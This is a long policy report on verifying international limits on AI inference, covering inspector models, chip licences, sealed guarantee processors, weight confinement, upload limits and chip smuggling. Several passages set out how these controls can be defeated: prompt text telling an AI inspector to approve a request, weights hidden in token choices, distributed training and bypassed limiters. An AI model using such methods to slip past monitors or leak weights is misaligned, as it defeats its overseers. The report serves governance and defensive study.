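Deciding whether someone used an approved model for a forbidden purpose requires judgement. Cankaya considers this the hardest violation to detect, and argues that a system able to catch it could also catch unapproved models. The proposal is to have AI inspectors on the isolated computers read the sampled exchanges and report only a verdict. In one existing design, the inspector can answer only true, false, unsure or error. This limits how much private information escapes, but leaves the other side little to examine if it disputes the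 verdict.

False alarms are a much larger problem here because forbidden uses are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier screens a million exchanges, of which ten are forbidden. Its inspector catches 90 per cent of forbidden exchanges and wrongly flags only one harmless exchange in a thousand. It will correctly flag nine exchanges and wrongly flag about 1,000, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. Someone must investigate more than 1,000 private conversations, or the two governments must accept that most alarms will go unexplained.

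A user can also deceive an inspector by hiding a forbidden request in a story, dividing it into harmless-looking pieces, or including text that instructs the inspector to approve it. Keeping the records helps, because a verifier can screen them again when better software becomes available, and a cheat cannot know what that software will detect. But the verifier might not discover a request for a weapon design until years after someone had used the answer.

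## Whether chips can be made to refuse unapproved models

Reruns and inspections reveal a violation only after someone has received the model's answer. Engineers have therefore proposed hardware that will run only models on the approved list.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes rules of this kind from verification, which lets a chip's owner prove what the chip has done. A rule works even against terrorists, who may not care about punishment, and powerful states, which can resist it. It can also protect privacy, because nobody needs to inspect a chip's work for violations that the hardware would have blocked. But rules are harder to build, and they give whoever writes them an easy way to control every chip.

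Enforcing rules also requires stronger physical protection than verification does. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider it sufficient for verification if tampering with many devices would leave traces. Enforcing a promise about future use requires hardware that disables itself before the owner can remove the restriction.

### Licences that expire

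Under the simplest rule, a chip stops working unless an authority keeps renewing its licence. The authority cannot rely on a "stop" command, because the owner controls the chip's connections and can block the message. Petrie and colleagues conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch.

The authority signs each licence with a secret key, and a circuit on the chip checks the signature. A valid licence adds to an allowance that the chip uses up as it works. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design in which thousands of these circuits each control a small part of the chip's essential logic. When the allowance runs out, those parts stop and the chip no longer works. A system of 10,000 circuits, each with 40,000 transistors, would use 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent. In another design, an unlicensed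 chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal speed. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence.

To stop owners from stockpiling licences, the chip can put a new random number in each request and require the authority's reply to include that number. A late request could prompt an inspection, although AI chips fail so often that a missing request alone is weak evidence of a violation.

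The length of a licence determines how much work a state's chips could do after it leaves the agreement. Suppose a state renews 30-day licences for 1,000 H100s and leaves the next day. At half their peak speed, the chips could still produce about 9 billion 1,000-token answers from the 70-billion-weight model. One-hour licences would reduce this to 13 million at most, but a fault at the licensing authority would then shut down honest users within an hour.

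The circuit checks the signature and the allowance but has no information about the model, so a licensed chip will run any model. Ordinary licences can be used to disable smuggled chips or punish an owner who fails an inspection, but they cannot enforce a list of approved models without other evidence of what the chip has been running.

### Licences tied to one model

The Oxford group describes a licence that works only with a particular inference plan. The operator submits the plan, and the authority signs a licence for a fingerprint of its weights, code and settings. The hardware then calculates the fingerprint of whatever the operator loads, and stays locked or runs slowly if the fingerprints differ. This would block unlisted models and altered copies of listed ones.

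The group considers ordinary licences workable on future chips, but calls this version speculative. Checking a model when it loads does not show what the machine is running an hour later, so the hardware would have to keep enforcing the plan after it had unlocked, and nobody has shown how to do that reliably. Also, among tens of thousands of chips, some will report a mismatch because of a fault, and locking them automatically would interrupt a lawful service.

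### Chips that load only signed software

Trusted execution environments, the protected areas that already support private AI services, could enforce a list of approved models through software. Gloria Z explains that when such a machine starts, a small program in the chip's permanent memory runs first and loads the next program, which loads another, until the operating system is running. With secure boot, the machine stops if any low-level software lacks a valid signature. The chip can also record a hash of each program as it loads, and attestation relies on this record.

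Neither feature can identify a forbidden model by itself. The program that serves the model would have to compare the model's fingerprint with the approved list, and the hardware would have to guarantee that nobody had replaced that program. On today's commercial chips, an operator can usually turn the protection off and run something else. The chip still works, but the operator cannot produce a valid attestation. Commercial systems therefore mostly provide evidence of what is running. They prevent a model from running only when someone withholds something the operator needs, such as the key to encrypted weights, until the attestation arrives.

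The record must also cover everything that affects how the software behaves. If a setting can turn off the model check and the hash does not include that setting, the safe and unsafe versions will have the same hash. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits stressed this kind of gap in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service. Even a complete record describes only how the machine started, and a later break-in could change what the machine does.

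Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated commercial attestation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a RAND finding that the H100's security features do not protect the chip itself from physical attack.

### A second processor in a sealed case

In a report for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Petrie and colleagues propose adding a separate processor to enforce the rules. They call the system a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Its "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions that pass in and out. A tamper-proof case encloses the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor.

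If sensors detect an attempt to open the case, the device erases its secret keys. It can also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. The sensors and fuses are separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

The guarantee processor could block an unapproved model, or allow it to run only with particular safeguards. An agreed group of governments could change the rules by signing an update. Devices might have to install updates every three months or stop working, which would prevent owners from keeping old rules indefinitely.

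Petrie and Aarne compare several ways to add these functions. Building them into the AI chip would be the most secure, but the design work would take one to four years, and the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in the development of leading models. If manufacturers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, this process would have finished between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build by 2030.

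Another option is to add controls to existing machines. A secure network card, for example, could inspect traffic between the AI chip and other computers. Outside companies might be able to make it without the chip manufacturer's help, but an owner might find it easier to separate from the chip than a built-in control. New firmware, the low-level software that controls a device, would be faster to install but would usually need the manufacturer's signature. Ordinary software would be fastest but would depend on the limited security already in the hardware.

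A rule about inference would take longer to establish than these dates suggest. Petrie and Aarne estimate the time until older chips are no longer useful for developing leading models, but those chips could still run models for years afterward. Retrofitting existing machines would help only if governments could find them and make their owners accept the change.

### Weights fixed in silicon

A manufacturer could also build one model's weights permanently into a chip. The chip could not load any other model, so it would not need to check a licence or a fingerprint. Gloria Z considers such chips possible but too restrictive for the industry, because each model would need its own manufacturing process and developers often release new models.

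Permanence would also be a safety problem if testers later found that an approved model was dangerous, because its developer could not correct the copies built into chips and regulators would have to collect or disable them. Fixed chips would be most useful for stable tasks that do not need the latest model. They would support a wider ban on unapproved models only if owners gave up their general-purpose chips.

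### Why a single chip cannot see enough

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need at least 13 chips, each with about 8 per cent of the model. No single chip can calculate the fingerprint of the whole model. A regulator could register a fingerprint for every slice, but operators divide models differently to suit their equipment, and each division produces different slices.

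A single chip may also lack the information to apply rules about use, because it may receive only lists of numbers from other chips, with no record of the user's identity or the original request. The Oxford group therefore expects most enforcement to work on pods, groups of dozens to hundreds of chips that run a model together. All traffic to and from a pod could pass through one gateway computer, which could check the complete model and inspect each request and answer. Nvidia already sells racks of 72 linked chips, which would make convenient pods.

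Pods are harder to keep sealed because their parts fail. Suppose each chip has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a month (an invented rate). A 72-chip rack would then have a 1 − 0.99^72, or about 52 per cent, chance of at least one failure that month. Operators would have to open about half their racks every month, each time with an inspector present, or leave broken chips in place and accept less computing power.

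FlexHEG could avoid some of this difficulty by letting the guarantee processors on separate chips exchange signed records of their work. Together, the processors could establish facts about a model that no single chip holds in full. For smaller models, a single chip could also still enforce the restriction. At one byte per weight, the 70-billion-weight model fits on one H100 with 10 gigabytes to spare.

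### How soon the controls could work

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart considered a system that would restrict nearly all AI chips to models approved by an international authority. They rated its feasibility as medium and estimated that it would take two to six years. They thought the restrictions might be feasible but very difficult if a dangerous model needed more than 64 leading chips, and that controlling all consumer hardware was probably infeasible if the model could run on it. They saw more promise in keeping a model's weights at a few closely monitored sites.

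The earliest date has passed without such a system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, rates ideas "requires R&D" if they are technically plausible but have no working prototype, and "near-term" if they need engineering but no basic research. The table combines its ratings with the other assessments.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Assessment by |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation built on today's commercial chips | Near-term | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
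| Attestation secure against a state | Requires R&D | The same paper |
| Expiring licences enforced by the chip | Requires R&D | The same paper |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | The same paper |
| Licences tied to one model | Speculative | The Oxford group, 2025 |
| Weights fixed in silicon | Possible, but too restrictive for industry | Gloria Z |

The April 2026 paper cites 18 months to four years of development for the less mature mechanisms, followed by four years for the new hardware to become widespread. If work began that month, the hardware would be widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder for governments to require the controls everywhere.

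The paper argues that the controls need not be perfect. They would deter companies and most criminals as long as breaking them cost more than complying. A state with a specialised laboratory could defeat the protection on individual chips, but could not easily repeat the work on thousands. A more serious threat, according to the paper, is that a state could secretly alter the design or manufacture of a whole production run.

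The difficulty of altering many chips is a better safeguard against unapproved large training runs than against unapproved inference. If a laboratory needed a week to alter each chip, altering 10,000 would take 192 years, but altering 16, which is enough to run a powerful model, would take less than four months.

Gloria Z's June 2026 assessment is more hopeful about the long term. It finds that today's trusted execution environments are too vulnerable for a treaty to rely on, but that designers could fix many of the weaknesses through years of attack testing and more open designs.

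### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to limit one use of its consumer chips. In early 2021, people were buying its gaming cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and gamers could not find enough of them. That February, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter designed to halve its mining speed without affecting games.

Nvidia's first limiter on mining speed failed within a month because of the company's own mistake. Nvidia introduced a revised limiter on several cards in May 2021. Miners recovered part of the lost speed within months, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored all of it. Ethereum ended mining four months later.

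Nvidia's mining limiter is an imperfect comparison for AI controls. It had to recognise one forbidden activity among everything a customer might do, whereas a chip with a list of approved models would refuse anything not on the list. A list is harder to evade by disguising the work, but it restricts lawful users far more. Nvidia also had no inspectors to visit miners, and owners of the cards faced no treaty penalty.

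The limiter shows how quickly a software bypass can spread. Altering chips in a laboratory takes time for each chip, but once someone has written a bypass, every owner of the same product can use it. A control on AI chips might have to hold for decades against states with much larger budgets than cryptocurrency miners have.

### The dispute over built-in controls

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, contained hidden security risks. American lawmakers had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, and Chinese officials suspected that the H20 might let someone track or disable it. Nvidia denied this.

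Nvidia set out its objection in August 2025, when its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips did not and should not have hidden access or remote off-switches. He argued that hackers and hostile governments could exploit such features, and that building them in would damage trust in American technology. His main precedent was the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to read protected messages and turned out to have security flaws. Reber did not object to optional monitoring software that customers control.

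Part of this objection applies even to a publicly known licensing system. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could license any chip, and an attack on the licensing service could shut down hospitals and businesses along with the intended target. Petrie and colleagues would let devices keep doing a basic set of safe tasks after their licences expire. That would limit the damage, but the rule would serve no purpose if those tasks included running unapproved models.

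The proposed answer to fears of hidden access is to publish the designs and let outsiders inspect them. That would not be enough for an advanced AI chip, because the Oxford group knows of no way to check a finished chip against its design without destroying the chip. Tests on a sample cannot prove that the other chips are identical. FlexHEG could place the controls in a simpler processor that both sides can examine, and one version would work without anyone having to trust the AI chip's internal workings.

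The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes Nvidia, has also questioned whether the proposed tracking would work. In March 2026 it called the requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

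Nvidia has since accepted more monitoring of its customers. In December 2026 it began requiring cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence verification tool (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). It also plans on-site inspections. These measures aim to stop the illegal diversion of chips and do not restrict which models customers run.

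The Chip Security Act would not require such a restriction either. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 version that gives the government a year to require some "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Periodic visits by auditors could count as such a mechanism without changing the hardware. In November, Congress was still negotiating the bill's inclusion in the annual defence act.

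Whoever can refuse a chip the licence it needs to run a model can also disable a rival's computers. Petrie and colleagues suggest that several governments could share this power. If all of them had to sign each licence, any one could shut down another's chips by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, no rival could do this, but each government could also license any model it wanted to run.

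Petrie and colleagues also describe a voluntary arrangement in which each state would lock its own chips to agreed rules for a fixed period, and the hardware would let the others verify that the lock was in place. States would renew their commitments before the old ones expired, so if one refused, the others would have some warning. No foreign authority would hold an off-switch, but the arrangement would bind only the chips that a state chose to include. They accept that a country able to make its own AI chips could gradually leave any such system by producing new chips without the controls.

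## Whether models can be kept from being copied, altered or made in secret

Chips without built-in controls matter less if their owners have no dangerous model to run on them. The other half of the scheme is therefore to confine the models. A verifier would have to know where every copy is, whether anyone has altered one, and whether anyone has secretly trained another.

### Keeping the weights in a few places

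Scher and Thiergart say that a verifier must know of and oversee every running copy of a model. They consider keeping the weights at a few monitored sites the most promising approach, and warn that this may be the "only chance" to monitor inference.

The sites must be secure against the developer as well as thieves. A company normally protects its model from outsiders and trusts its own senior staff, but under a treaty, the company or its government may want a hidden copy.

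Each extra site adds risk, because one escaped copy can be duplicated any number of times. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 1 per cent chance of losing a copy in any year. The chance of at least one loss in ten years is then 26 per cent with three sites (1 − 0.99^30) and over 99 per cent with 50.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* describes what a secure site might look like. The building has thick concrete walls, a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and a single entrance for people, power and data cables. Guards search everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another. Owners would finish the building before training starts and restrict movement from then on, because a verifier who arrives after training cannot rule out that someone has already copied the model. Scher and Thiergart expect that security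 against the most capable states could take many years to develop.

Another suggestion is for developers to encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them, which would let developers distribute the weights more widely. But anyone who extracted a key from one of those chips could unlock the model.

The other, which they call speculative, is to split each run between ordinary, unmonitored chips and a monitored centre. The chips could run nearly all of the model's layers, while the centre kept the weights of one layer and ran that layer itself. Nobody could finish an answer without the centre, so it would have a record of all inference. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) explores a related arrangement, in which several parties train and run a model together without ever assembling its full weights.

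Split inference works only if outsiders cannot reproduce the missing step. The operator of the other layers would see that step's inputs and outputs, and could try to train a replacement on them. The method would also be slow. In Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, each token travels between layers as 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes. A 1,000-token answer would require sending about 33 megabytes in each direction. Because the model produces tokens one after another, a round trip of 50 milliseconds would limit each answer to 20 tokens a second.

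### Limits on outbound data

If guards can stop people from leaving with a drive, the main way left to steal a model is through the data cable. A limit on outbound data makes this slow. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, calculated that at one gigabyte a day, a two-terabyte model would take 2,000 days to steal. A one-terabyte model would take 1,000 days, nearly three years, and might be obsolete by then.

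A company with many customers could not operate under such a low limit. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI sends out about one terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of a leading model. A limit high enough for that traffic would let a thief who controlled the whole connection steal the model in a day.

The post proposes compressing the answers so that the limit can be lower. Computers on both sides of the limit run the same small language model to predict the next token of each answer, so predictable text takes very little data to send. In tests on real chatbot conversations, this reduced the text to between 9 and 18 per cent of its original size, which would extend the time from one day to between five and ten. Asking the model that writes the answers to rewrite them as briefly as possible could extend it to about 20 days for mathematics and coding.

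The table shows how long a thief would take to send out a file if they could use the entire limit. The 100-gigabyte column roughly corresponds to OpenAI's estimated traffic after tenfold compression. Fine-tuning can produce an adapter, a small file of extra numbers that changes how an existing model behaves.

| File | 1 GB a day | 100 GB a day | 1 TB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of 1 TB | 1,000 days | 10 days | 1 day |
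| Adapter of 100 MB | 2.4 hours | 86 seconds | 9 seconds |

Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that a thief could shrink a model to about one bit per weight, then repair some of the damage with further training. If the original used eight bits per weight, a theft that would have taken 1,000 days would take 125.

Redwood Research was more hopeful about protecting a company's best model. If running the model for customers took far more computation than training it, the developer would do better to spend more on training, so the model's total output should be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the model itself. Redwood estimated a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60 per cent chance that they would at least be a useful defence.

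### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A thief who controls the server could hide pieces of the weights in answers to customers. At many points in a text, several next tokens would look natural, so the choice among them can carry a hidden message.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) rerun a model's answers with the recorded random seed to limit how much weight data a thief can hide in them. Fixing the seed leaves the server almost no choice of tokens. A position where the check would accept *k* tokens can carry at most log₂ *k* bits of hidden data, so a position where it would accept only one can carry none. Adding up these amounts gives an upper limit on the size of any leak that passes the check, however the thief encodes the data.

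Tests of the method used four models and 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, the method cut the amount of data that could leak to less than 0.5 per cent of what could leak without it. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

Rounding can cause mismatched tokens even in honest answers, which makes it hard to decide when to raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatched token in 41 to 87 per cent of honest answers, depending on the model. They therefore combine weak evidence from many answers in a way that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent. Their method caught every attack by a server that did not know the random seeds, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false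 alarms. When they set the earlier method to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, it missed these attacks and flagged every honest stream of answers.

An attacker who knew the seeds could hide a leak better by changing only tokens that rounding might have changed anyway. Some of these leaks, at up to 0.03 bits per token, went unnoticed through all 250 answers in the test. At a terabyte of text a day, or about 500 billion tokens, a leak at that rate would carry nearly two gigabytes a day. Leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 530 days, but a 100-megabyte adapter would take less than an hour and a half. Longer monitoring might catch the theft of the model, but it would be too late to stop the theft of the adapter.

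Both methods assume an honest developer whose server an intruder has taken over. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the logs can be trusted, that the computer used for the reruns is uncompromised, and that there is no other way for data to leave the building. Under a treaty, the developer itself may be the adversary, so the verifier would need independent control over all three.

### What laboratories protect against now

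Rinberg and colleagues use five security levels from a RAND report. A system at the third level can probably stop criminal gangs or insiders, and a system at the fifth could plausibly stop most of the highest-priority operations by the most capable states. They intend their method to help laboratories move from the third level to the fourth and prepare for the fifth.

In May 2025 Anthropic described measures to protect its weights from non-state attackers, including limits on outbound data and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's policy, which did not require these measures to stop "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". A treaty partner would worry about those insiders most. Anthropic has since revised the policy. The post also argues that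 a developer's weights are only as safe as the companies whose computers hold them, so a verifier would have to inspect the cloud providers too.

An incident in 2026 showed that even when a model's weights stay secure, people can misuse the model if oversight of its use fails. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's service. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of the access after an outside tip, closed it the same day, and reported that nobody had taken any weights.

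In November 2026, Anthropic's head announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Better security would make a model harder to steal, but it would not by itself show a foreign government that the company had made no extra copies.

### Altering a model

Fine-tuning is cheap because the model has already learned most of what it needs, so the developer can use far less text than in the original training. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which corresponds to more than 15 trillion tokens at six operations per weight per token. Fine-tuning all its weights on 100 million tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth as many. That would take 135 chip-hours on H100s running at half their peak speed, and would cost $270 at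 $2 per chip-hour.

Such a small job would be very hard to detect from outside. 128 chips could finish it in about an hour, which a monthly account of the site's computing could easily miss. On governed hardware, the altered model's fingerprint or its behaviour in an exact rerun could still expose the change. Scher and Thiergart also suggest keeping tamper-resistant records of each model's history, which could show that a version in service differs only slightly from one that passed its tests. None of these checks helps once someone has taken a copy elsewhere.

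Developers could try to make models that resist alteration. Scher and Thiergart point out that most research on such models considers attackers who spend less than 1 per cent of the original training cost. A state might spend more than it cost to train the model, if it could keep the work secret.

### Slow links between groups of chips

Training a powerful new model takes far more computing than altering an existing one, so inspectors have more to look for. To hinder such training, Scher and Thiergart would allow only slow links between groups of 128 chips.

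They calculate the limit using Llama 3.1 405B. In ordinary training, each group processes a batch of text in 6.2 seconds and then exchanges an adjustment for every weight, which comes to about 812 gigabytes in each direction, or 131 gigabytes a second. Inference only needs to pass text in and out, which they estimate takes at most 85 kilobytes a second. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much communication.

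Developers can narrow this gap by letting each group train alone for 100 steps before it shares its adjustments, and by compressing the adjustments 100-fold. Together these changes would reduce the traffic to about 13 megabytes a second. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a limit of one megabit, or 125 kilobytes, a second, which is enough to carry text but would still make training about 100 times slower.

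Under that limit, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a group would take 75 days. Operators would need a switch that allowed fast links perhaps once every 48 hours, and inspectors or cameras to watch it. A metal cage around each group could block hidden radio links. Groups that produce images or video would need a higher limit or extra oversight.

The slow links would also hinder theft, though less than they hinder training. At 125 kilobytes a second, one group could send out 10.8 gigabytes a day, so it would need about 93 days to send out a one-terabyte model. A hundred groups that each sent a different part could send out the whole model in a day, so the site would still need an overall limit on outbound data.

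A cheat might instead give each group different layers of one enormous model. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 128 groups could then process only 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 if compression made them 100 times faster. The real Llama run was about 2,000 times faster than the higher figure. However, *Unextractable Protocol Models* cites research showing that this way of dividing a model needs less communication relative to computing as models grow.

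The limit would be less useful if developers spent most of their training budget generating practice text, because that is inference and needs only slow links.

### Training over the internet

Researchers have already trained a fairly large model over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-weight model that volunteers trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, joining and leaving as they wished. The software compressed their updates to the weights more than 146-fold, and the model was competitive with others of similar size trained in single data centres.

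Scher and Thiergart assumed 100-fold compression. With 146-fold compression, their limit would make training about 70 times slower. If each group could also train alone for 500 steps, as researchers have done with much smaller models, training would be only about 14 times slower. Inspectors could respond by lowering the limit, but inference needs 85 kilobytes a second, so they couldn't lower it much unless operators compressed the text.

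Hidden sites are a harder problem, because no inspector controls their connections. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer who has about two years to complete a training run split among many sites. Each site has no more computing speed than the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered. The table shows the cheapest set-up that reaches 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold, at different internet speeds.

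| Connection per site | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megabits a second | 16 | $12.9 million |
| 100 megabits a second | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 30 megabits a second | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 10 megabits a second | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

Judging by the last row, slow links would still be a serious obstacle inside an inspected data centre, where the limit would be another ten times lower. But the average American household can already upload at 57 megabits a second, and anyone who owns a site worth hundreds of thousands of dollars can afford a faster connection. Rahman thinks that keeping such people off fast internet is infeasible and that they could disguise the traffic. The paper favours tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, and limiting the memory as well as the speed of unregistered sites.

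These costs come from a model fitted to much smaller experiments. *Covenant-72B*, the largest published run using this family of methods, took about a twentieth of 10^25 operations. Rahman is confident that distributed training can exceed the legal thresholds, but much less sure of the exact figures for the largest runs.

Secret training may not be worthwhile for someone who only wants to run a forbidden model. Rahman estimates that matching the computing used to train Llama 3.1 405B would take 625 hidden sites and $441 million of hardware, but anyone can download that model. Secret training makes sense mainly for a state that wants a better model than the public ones.

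### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without obtaining the weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission. The company says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, violating its terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not stand out among paying customers.

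Limits on outbound data would not stop this, because the company means to send the answers. If each answer had 1,000 tokens (an assumed length), 16 million of them would fill about 32 gigabytes, or 3 per cent of the size of a one-terabyte model. At its estimated traffic, OpenAI would send that much in 46 minutes. Reruns would not reveal a problem either, because the approved model produced every answer.

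Training a model with 70 billion weights on these answers would also take little compute, about 6.7 × 10^21 operations. Sixteen H100s at half speed could finish in ten days, and the job would fall below the level at which MIRI's draft requires approval for new training. The student would probably be weaker than its teacher, and it would need a capable model to start from. But its fingerprint would be new, so a verifier who searched only for copies of the original would miss it.

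The remaining defences are to check who the customers are, limit how much each can query the model, and look for accounts that act together. The strictest confinement would limit access to a small number of trusted users, but this would sacrifice most of the model's commercial value.

### A withdrawn model and a published one

In June 2026, a US order that relied on export controls took Anthropic's two most advanced models offline. The company restored them on 1 July. The order worked because customers had only sent questions to computers that Anthropic used and had no copies of the weights, so Anthropic alone could end everyone's access.

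Even then, outsiders could see only that the public service had stopped. Anthropic still had the weights, and to find out whether the company's staff were using them, a foreign government would have needed inspectors at every site that held a copy.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is beyond the reach of such an order. Its weights have been public since 4 November 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that anyone can download them from the website Hugging Face and run the model independently. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fit on two of the $90 drives that Baker and colleagues priced and would download in a little over six hours at one gigabit a second. Moving them out of a secure site limited to one gigabyte a day would have taken more than seven years.

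A government could order Hugging Face to remove the file, or forbid companies to offer the model, but neither step would delete existing copies. To show that the model was gone, a verifier would have to find everyone who had downloaded it or been given a copy. Moonshot could influence what those people received only before it published the model, when, as Constantin reported, it cut hacking data from the training material. Regulators can still keep K3.1 Pro off governed machines, but anyone with enough ungoverned hardware can run it.

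## How much hardware lies outside and what it can run

No agreement on inference is in force, so almost every AI chip is ungoverned today. Negotiators need to know how much hardware would remain ungoverned under an agreement. Some owners would hide or smuggle chips. Other hardware would not be covered because its cluster was too small, its site had a military exemption, its factory was outside the agreement, or it was an ordinary consumer product. Public data is fairly good for some of these groups and almost nonexistent for others.

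Researchers know the world's total AI computing capacity reasonably well. The research group Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In July 2026 Epoch AI listed more than 60 very large data centres, some still under construction, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100s. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) puts their share at roughly 27 per cent of the world's AI computing, which implies a total of about 44 million H100-equivalents.

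Most of this hardware would be easy to register. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. But if their share hasn't changed since, other owners have nearly 13 million H100-equivalents.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so smuggling into China is the best evidence of how much hardware gets past a control that a government is trying to enforce.

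Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate was about 3 per cent of the world's capacity at the time and a third of China's.

The estimate combines two methods, because a smuggler must first divert a chip from its lawful route and then find a buyer. For diversion, the researchers listed the cases alleged in indictments and news reports, which involve almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to about 530,000 to account for undetected cases. For resale, they multiplied the number of brokers in China by the number of chips each one sells, then added an allowance for buyers who do not use brokers, which gave about 700,000.

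The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10 and 80 per cent. If every allegation were true, the 300,000 known cases would imply a total of 375,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 3 million at 10 per cent. An earlier estimate of 452,000, by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, falls within that range, but the two estimates are not fully independent because both draw on the same 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security.

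China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the gap as a sign of smuggling, though it is not proof.

Investigators have documented far smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that studies illicit networks, traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It considers this count almost certainly too low because it includes only chips named in the documents. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a single seizure of almost the same value. The sender had declared the servers as electric components.

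Large cases suggest that paperwork and visits can fail. American prosecutors allege that three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, diverted $2.5 billion of equipment. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the three are accused of faking documents and using dummy equipment to pass audits. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI allows that none of them may have reached China.

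Even the low estimate of 290,000 H100-equivalents would fill 18,000 clusters of the size that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unregistered. These chips are outside American control, but their owners may have little reason to hide them from Beijing, since reselling them is legal in China. If China joined an agreement and meant to keep it, its government could probably register many of them. The chips would also be a convenient reserve if China meant to cheat, because the other side has no sales records for them.

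### Chips with no known address

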